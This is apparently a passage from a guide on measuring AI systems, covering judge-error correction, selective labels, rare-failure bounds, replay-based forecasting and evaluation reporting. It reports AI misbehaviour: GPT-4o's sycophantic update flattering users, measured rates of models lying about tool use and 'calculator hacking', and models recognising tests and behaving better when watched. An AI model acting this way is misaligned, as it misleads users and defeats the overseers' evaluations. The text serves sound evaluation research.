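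But the assistant may write tidy code that reviewers like and the engineers don't fully understand. When the engineers modify it six months later, they make more mistakes. If immediately approved changes in the assistant's group really have 0.3 defects each, the average for that group is 0.36. The assistant has then increased defects by about 13%, and no amount of extra approval data would reveal the increase. Xia and Miller's findings on corrective maintenance make this a realistic worry.

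The company could add a surrogate for the missing route, such as a test of whether engineers can explain the code they submitted. It could also follow part of the trial for a full year and measure the index's average error, as in prediction-powered inference. It would have to measure this error separately for each group, because any difference between the groups' errors would bias the estimated effect by the same amount.

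### Labels from the wrong cases

All these methods assume that the labelled cases represent the cases whose scores the evaluator wants to correct. For example, using METR's maintainer reviews to correct scores for all of SWE-bench Verified would assume that maintainers of the projects METR didn't cover are equally strict. Labelling only the answers that users complained about would be worse, because the judge probably got those wrong most often.

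Evaluators can also bias the correction by using the same sample to tune the judge and to correct its scores. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the correction. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with 200 human labels, its error will be smaller on those answers than on the rest.

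Evaluators would also like to reuse the labels they collected for an old model when they test a new one, which is harder. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Suppose the new model is right 90% of the time, so the judge in the earlier example passes 87.5% of its answers. The formula gives exactly 90%, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract about 3 points, as it did for the old model, and give about 84%.

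The advantage disappears if the new model changes the judge's error rates. Suppose both models are 66.7% accurate, but the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 80% to 60%. The judge now passes 76.7% of the new model's answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 75.6%, so the evaluator would report a 9-point improvement that didn't happen.

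### How much do error rates change between models?

A judge's error rates can differ enough between models to reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with the other. Both intervals for the difference excluded zero by a wide margin. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

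Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, which is far too much. The estimate was almost the same with either judge, perhaps because the method gives little weight to poor judges and so relied mostly on the same small set of labels. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

He recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, with a confidence interval, and checking whether it differs between models. A clear difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but finding none is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the check showed no clear difference, yet the correction using shared error rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

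Judges can also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges on older models' answers to difficult mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 points. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's judge of freelance projects, which was tuned on earlier models, scored GPT-5.5 far too high.

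The safest approach is to label a new random sample for every model, though this requires much of the labeling that reusing a correction would avoid. Checking whether the old error rates still apply also takes more labeling as models improve. Measuring specificity to within about 4 points (one standard error) takes 100 wrong answers. A model that is right two-thirds of the time gives 100 wrong answers in 300, but a model that is right 95% of the time needs 2,000, and people have to check them all to find the wrong ones. If the evaluator skips the check and specificity has fallen from 80% to 60%, the corrected failure rate for the better model will be 3.7% instead of the true 5%.

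## How are outcomes and rare failures measured once a model is in use?

Companies mostly measure a model in use by comparing it with an older version on randomly chosen users, releasing it in stages, and reviewing samples of its work. With millions of users, they can detect small changes in common outcomes. They have much more trouble measuring failures that happen once in a million uses and outcomes they never see.

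### Split tests, staged release and sampled review

In a split test, also called an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users the new version of a model and leaves the others with the old one. Like METR's comparison of two Claude models, this is a randomized trial in which everyone has AI. Its main advantage is its size, which makes small changes detectable. Suppose 2% of users complain about the old version and 2.2% about the new one. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 percentage points, so the company would probably miss the change. With a million in each group, the standard error is 0.02 percentage points, and the change would be obvious.

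In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can affect, but only if each stage lasts long enough for the fault to appear. A one-day stage can't show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over several months.

Companies also have people or an automated judge grade a random sample of conversations, which can catch failures that users don't notice. Surveying users is a poor substitute. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

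### An update that passed its tests

A model can do well in offline tests, which involve no users, and still behave badly in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model. The update's offline results generally looked good, and a small split test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

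OpenAI had no offline test for sycophancy at that stage. The split test tracked users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so it judged the update using the kind of feedback it had partly trained it on. A bigger split test would have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed the problem. OpenAI published no figures, so the size of the gap between approval and behaviour is unknown.

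### Outcomes for only some cases

A company often learns the outcome only for cases that its model let through, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A bank that uses a model to approve loans finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the refused ones would have. Suppose it approves 760 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 3.9%. The bank can't tell from its records whether the other 240 would also have defaulted at 3.9%, in which case refusing them achieved nothing, or whether half of them would have defaulted, in which case the model is very good.

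Courts have the same problem with bail, since only released defendants can fail to return for trial. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes by comparing judges. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of people the strict judge detains. Outcomes remain unknown for defendants whom every judge would detain.

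Studies of AI-written code can have this gap too. Xia and Miller's study of accepted code, for example, doesn't show how the rejected patches would have turned out. A company that stopped reviewing patches could have a much higher defect rate.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

If chance played a known part in which cases got through, evaluators can correct for the missing ones. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each observed case as 1/π cases, where π is the probability (or propensity) that the case got through. For N applicants, the estimated default rate is

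(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ.

The sum covers the approved applicants, and yᵢ is 1 if applicant i defaulted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank approved every low-risk applicant, a random half of the medium-risk ones and a random tenth of the high-risk ones.

| Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 low-risk | 600 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 300 medium-risk | 150 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
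| 100 high-risk | 10 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 in total | 760 | 30 | | 72 |

The weighted estimate is 72 defaults in 1,000, or 7.2%, the rate the bank should expect if it approved everyone. The estimate is right on average, but cases with large weights make it noisy. One more default among the ten high-risk borrowers would raise it to 8.2%.

The method fails if the bank never approves high-risk applicants, because their propensity is zero and no borrower in the records can represent them. The bank could conclude only that the overall rate lies between 4.2%, if none of the 100 would default, and 14.2%, if all of them would. Weighting also gives misleading results if loan officers used unrecorded impressions to approve the most promising tenth of the high-risk applicants instead of a random tenth.

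Untried actions are usually a problem for language models because a new model will rarely write exactly the same reply as the old one. A company can therefore use almost none of the user reactions in its old logs to estimate how users will react to the new model. Weighting is more practical for choices from a short list, such as which of two models should answer a request. To use it, the company has to send some requests of every kind to each model at random and record the probability of each choice.

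### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it describes. Juan Perdomo, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose some borrowers have an 8% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate, but the bank's model estimates 12%. The bank charges them more, and the higher payments raise their chance of defaulting to 12%. The model now looks well calibrated, although it overestimated their risk at the normal rate. A correct prediction can also look wrong. If a sepsis alert prompts treatment that works, the alert may be counted as a false alarm.

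Retraining doesn't solve this, because the bank's next model would learn that 12% of these borrowers default, and the bank would go on charging them the higher interest rate. To find out what happens at the normal rate, the bank has to offer it to a random share of them despite the prediction. Hospitals can avoid the effect during testing by running a model without showing its predictions to staff.

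### Changing users and tasks

Results can get worse even if the model stays the same, because people start using it differently. Suppose a coding assistant succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. In its first month, 90% of its tasks are easy, and its overall success rate is 90.5%. Six months later, engineers trust it with more difficult work, so half of its tasks are hard and its success rate falls to 72.5%. The assistant may well be more useful than before. If the company can tell easy tasks from hard ones, reporting them separately would show that the success rate on each hasn't changed.

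Such changes, which researchers call drift, can be as large as the differences between models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The median rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused the variation.

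### The rule of three

Some harmful failures are too rare to appear in testing at all. If a model fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

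p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For a model with a million uses a day, the test can't exclude 1,000 failures a day, though the true number might be zero. Showing with the same confidence that there is at most one failure a day would take 3 million trials without a failure.

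The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Running 300 prompts ten times each gives less information than running 3,000 different prompts once each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

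Reviewers can concentrate on suspicious conversations, but then most of the uncertainty comes from the ones that looked safe. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of those and find 50 failures, which implies about 500 among the flagged conversations. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or nearly 3,000, could still be failures.

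### Forecasting failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. A model's replies vary, so a request it refuses at first might succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Measuring this probability gives more information than recording the result of one attempt. In a large set of requests, a few will have a much higher probability than the rest.

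The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −ln p for the riskiest request by a constant factor, where p is that request's elicitation probability. In this invented example, −ln p halves each time.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

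An evaluator who has tested 1,000 requests can estimate the first two rows and forecast the others. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, with −log(−log p) on one axis and the logarithm of the number of requests on the other. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the worst flood in a century, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

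They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the riskiest request's true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average error in absolute terms was below 2 percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

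Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and looked for useful instructions, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

A rare failure also becomes more likely as the number of requests grows. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average when they started from 1,000 requests.

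The method has not been tested on real use. The simulated deployments had at most 500,000 requests, far below the billions that popular models receive, and those requests came from the same source as the test requests. Attackers who change their approach when an attempt fails could find weaknesses that no test request came close to revealing.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of new models' failure rates with the rates after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with one model, removed the last reply and had the next model write a new one. Hospitals do something similar when they run a model silently on real cases, without using its output in care. An automated judge counted the bad replies to produce the forecast. After the release, the same judge graded the new model's replies to real users.

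Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of the real ones and about 5% of the replayed ones as tests. For ordinary evaluations, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as the number of bad replies per 100,000.

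| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay-based forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. For disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (those of at least a factor of 1.5), compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

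A simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the rate better than this assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours, and their average score was no better. They did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting those cases afterwards guarantees that an assumption of no change looks bad. The researchers finalised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its results, and later corrected errors in the figures used for comparison.

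Much of the error may be fixable. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, some failure rates still differed greatly from those in real use because the test software didn't match the product. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replays can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which would be a form of inverse-propensity weighting.

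The forecasts also predict the judge's verdicts, not harm to users. If the judge misses a certain kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate no matter how common that deception is.

### Field tests at NIST

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) has people use an application and compares the results with those from fixed prompts. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them with fixed prompts (model testing), by having people try to make them fail (red teaming), and by having people use them for an ordinary purpose (field testing).

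NIST (2025) gives example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores can't be compared between applications, but each application's scores depended on the type of test. The trip planner and television guide looked riskier when people used them, and the meal planner looked safer. The field scores include users' opinions as well as annotators' judgments, but the pattern is the same with the annotators' judgments alone.

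One possible reason is that NIST used very few fixed prompts. The meal planner had eight, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A few strange requests can largely determine the results of such a small test, even though ordinary users may never make them.

The field tests still differed from real use. NIST ran them in what it calls "pseudo-real world conditions" and gave the testers their tasks. Afterwards it asked them how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. It did not check whether they cooked it or whether it triggered an allergy, so even the field scores are proxies for real-world outcomes.

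### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can recruit testers as NIST did, but only the company can run a split test on its own users or draw a random sample of their conversations. Privacy and trade secrets are obstacles to sharing those conversations. Rao and colleagues also found that developers often don't know how other businesses use their models, because those businesses don't tell them.

OpenAI's published failure rates cover only part of its models' use. They come from conversations that ChatGPT users let the company use to improve its models. They leave out ChatGPT Enterprise, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. Failure rates could be quite different in these excluded uses, and outsiders cannot measure them.

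*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested public conversations as a substitute for private ones. It used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. WildChat contains little work with tools, and the errors were about 37 times as large for the misbehaviour most relevant to such work as for the rest. Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning, and hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

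Sheahan and Carroll could calculate these errors only because they work at OpenAI and had the real failure rates. They also used WildChat to test models from other companies, but had no real rates to compare with those results. An outside researcher who uses WildChat has no real rates for any model.

A company could let an auditor check its forecasts by depositing them before releasing a model and later providing a random sample of real conversations with the names removed. Removing names might not be enough to protect users, since timestamps and request details can still identify them.

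## What should an evaluation report state, and what do reports state now?

An evaluation report should state exactly what quantity it estimates, how the evaluator chose the tasks, and how many times the model attempted each one. It should also give an uncertainty interval, the sources of uncertainty that the interval leaves out, a baseline, and the closest available evidence about real-world outcomes. Few reports include all of this. Most benchmark papers have reported no uncertainty, and AI developers often publish error bars without explaining what the bars represent.

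### The record in 445 benchmark papers

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The papers appeared at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, most of them in the later years.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
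| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The 16.0% is about 71 papers. None of these practices involves checking scores against real outcomes. The comparison with a more realistic setting comes closest, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

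These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. That much disagreement could move the 16% by several points, but most papers probably still lacked proper statistics. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, the year Miller published his guide to error bars. Practice may have improved since then.

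### What model reports state

AI developers now put error bars on some of their charts, but readers often can't tell what the bars represent. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* looks at how several organisations label them. Scale AI labelled the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors, but only in two views of the data. METR's time horizon chart was the only one he found that used 95% intervals.

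Anthropic described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that these bars could show either a standard error or a confidence interval, which is about twice as wide. The phrase may also mean that Anthropic resampled only the model's attempts at each problem, in which case the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Some reports omit the numbers needed to calculate an uncertainty interval. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR's summary states that the model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. The summary doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts.

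The summary does state the test's most important limit, that METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. An interval would not have supplied one. If the model had solved 30 of the 38 tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 64% to 89%, but that range would apply only to tasks of similar difficulty. METR would still not know how hard a task the model could do.

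A report should also state where its evidence came from and who could change the text. METR's summary for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, is a good example. METR (2026) based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. These details help readers decide how much to rely on Anthropic's figures, which they couldn't judge from error bars.

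### What official and medical guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI benchmarks is recent and voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. It observed that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that developers are free to ignore the draft's recommendations.

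Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, covers how to run automated tests but not how to interpret the results, the step in which evaluators decide what a score means for real use. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which other guides cover, including NIST's draft.

Bean and colleagues propose a checklist for benchmark designers. They ask designers to report the sample size, justify its statistical power, give uncertainty estimates for all the main scores, and discuss how the benchmark relates to real applications. Designers who skip an item should explain why.

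Medical researchers have used reporting checklists for decades, and many journals require them. Under CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomized trials, researchers should report the estimated effect on each outcome and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, they should also report which version of the AI they tested, how its output contributed to decisions, and how they analysed its errors. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, includes confidence intervals for performance measures, including for important groups of patients.

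AI evaluators could adopt most of these items with little change. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, for example, readers couldn't tell whether the tool gave poor advice or clinicians ignored good advice unless they knew how often clinicians followed the alerts.

A checklist makes a study's weaknesses easier to find but doesn't fix them, since a researcher can fully report a trial that measured the wrong outcome. The Kenyan researchers made weaknesses in their study easier to find by reporting both raw and adjusted results.

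The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for evaluations whose methods are sound and whose results can be reproduced and apply outside the test setting. Signatories send their model reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so the public may not see all the detail.

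### Standard errors or 95% intervals on charts

Arawjo thinks charts should show 95% intervals, because people tend to read any error bar as a range that almost certainly contains the true value. A bar of one standard error on each side contains it only about 68% of the time. Readers also assume that two models really differ if their bars don't overlap, which makes them overconfident when the bars show standard errors.

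Checking for overlap doesn't work well with 95% intervals either. If two equally wide 95% bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, which is already strong evidence of a difference. If two standard-error bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence. Bars extending about 1.4 standard errors each way would just touch when the p-value is at the usual 0.05 threshold, but only if the models had answered different questions. Models usually answer the same questions, and no bar around a single score can show the extra precision of a paired comparison.

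It's therefore best to plot 95% intervals for the scores and to report a separate interval for any difference between scores that the text relies on. Standard errors still belong in a table, because other researchers can use them to combine results. Arawjo agrees that they should be reported and objects only to drawing them as error bars.

He would also replace the bars with shading that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the 99.9% interval. In experiments that Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher published in 2014, people drew more accurate conclusions from a similar design than from bar charts with error bars. Labelling the error bars is simpler and probably matters more, because a reader can double a standard error only if the chart identifies it as one.

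### One analysis or several, and plans fixed in advance

Someone deciding whether to buy a model usually wants one number, but reasonable analyses can disagree, as they did about the pace of research at Anthropic. It helps if the evaluator chooses the main analysis in a written plan before seeing the results, so that the results can't influence the choice.

In his study of economic benchmarks, Zhu set four hypotheses with numerical thresholds in advance. One was that removing the effect of release date would lower the main factor's share of the variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed. Without a threshold set in advance, he could easily have described the drop as a large effect that confirmed his expectation.

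A fixed threshold prevents an evaluator from changing the standard after seeing the results, but the interval around this drop was so wide that it included zero. Readers learned more from the estimate and its interval than they would have from the word "failed" alone.

The plan didn't specify which prediction method to use when testing whether several factors predicted scores better than one. Zhu chose ridge regression, a linear method, because it had the lowest prediction error. That is a sensible reason and doesn't depend on which answer the method favoured. But the result reverses with decision-tree methods, so the conclusion depended on a choice he made after the plan. Zhu disclosed this and gave the results for all four methods, so readers can judge the choice.

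The main objection to fixed plans is that evaluators learn important things from the results. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only after recommending the benchmark, and a plan that required keeping those tasks would have preserved a bad measurement. In such cases, the evaluator can report both the planned result and a corrected one.

An evaluator who removes broken tasks must not choose which tasks to check based on how the model did on them. Suppose 25 of 100 tasks are broken, and a model passes 80 of the 100, including 20 of the broken ones. An evaluator who checks only the 20 failures will remove 5 broken tasks, which raises the score to 80 out of 95, or 84%. Checking every task would remove all 25 and leave 60 passes out of 75, which is still 80%. People tend to look harder at results that disappoint them, so a report should state which tasks the evaluator checked as well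 as which ones it removed.

### A conclusion can be right when its evidence is inadequate

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the report's argument about misalignment on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

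Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This last criticism is serious because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a set of tests indicates low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 91% sure after a reassuring result. Repeating the same tests many times would narrow the error bars but wouldn't make the tests better at detecting danger.

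One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, the report rates it only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, so the strength of the main claim depends on how independent the supporting evidence is. If the initial chance of misalignment is 20% and four independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds, the chance falls to 1.5%. If the four pieces overlap so much that they amount to one, it falls only to 11%.

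Anthropic says models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which might weaken several of the claims at once. An interval around each test result wouldn't measure this dependence between the claims.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the survey's framing and response options were poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

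An interval would have helped with only one of these faults, the small sample. For example, if all 20 people in a survey answer no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would answer yes is 14%. That calculation can't correct a badly worded question or a gap in the argument.

METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't carry out research in key fields on its own, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The absence of such reports is evidence from actual use and doesn't depend on the survey, but it is weak because a company might keep an automated laboratory secret.

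A report also needs to distinguish between separate conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. In its accompanying study of Anthropic's research, METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. When evidence is this ambiguous, an honest report describes the competing interpretations and what evidence would decide between them.

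### A short model report

The following report is invented. A company has tested whether to replace its coding assistant, A, with a new one, B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | B writes acceptable patches for small bugs more often than A. |
| Estimand | The difference between B and A in the share of small Python bugs for which one attempt produces a patch that a maintainer would accept unchanged. Every project counts equally. |
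| Systems | Fixed versions of A and B, with the company's usual prompt and tools and a limit of $5 per attempt. |
| Sample | 240 bugs, six chosen at random from each of 40 projects. The evaluator chose the projects at random from the company's 400. Each assistant attempted each bug once. |
| Result | B: 132 of 240 accepted (55%). A: 108 of 240 (45%). Difference: 10 points, 95% interval 2 to 18, allowing for similar bugs within a project. |
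| Human baseline | Reviewers accepted 30 of 40 patches by the company's engineers (75%, interval 60% to 86%). They didn't know who or what had written any patch. |
| Plan | Written before the test. The evaluator made one change, replacing four bugs with incomplete descriptions before either assistant attempted them. |
| Choice that matters most | If patches needing less than ten minutes of changes also count as acceptable, B's lead is 4 points (interval −4 to 12). |
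| Not in the interval | Different prompts, stricter or more lenient reviewers (only four took part), larger tasks, and future updates to either assistant. |
| Nearest outcome evidence | In a separate trial, engineers fixed 300 bugs, with 150 assigned at random to each assistant. Within 30 days, 9 of the fixes made with B and 8 of those made with A needed further repair, a difference of 0.7 points (interval −5 to 6). The company has no data on hours saved or on defects after a year. |
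| Independence | The company's staff ran the tests. The vendor of B read the report but couldn't change it. |

The main result is that the interval for the difference between A and B excludes zero. A chart of the two scores would not have shown this, because their separate 95% intervals overlap (about 47% to 63% for B and 37% to 53% for A).

If the assistants cost the same, the company has a reasonable case for switching to B. The case is weaker if its engineers routinely fix small flaws themselves, because B's lead then shrinks to 4 points and could be due to chance. The company should keep reviewing patches, since its maintainers would reject 45% of B's. It would need a trial that measures hours to tell whether B saves any time.
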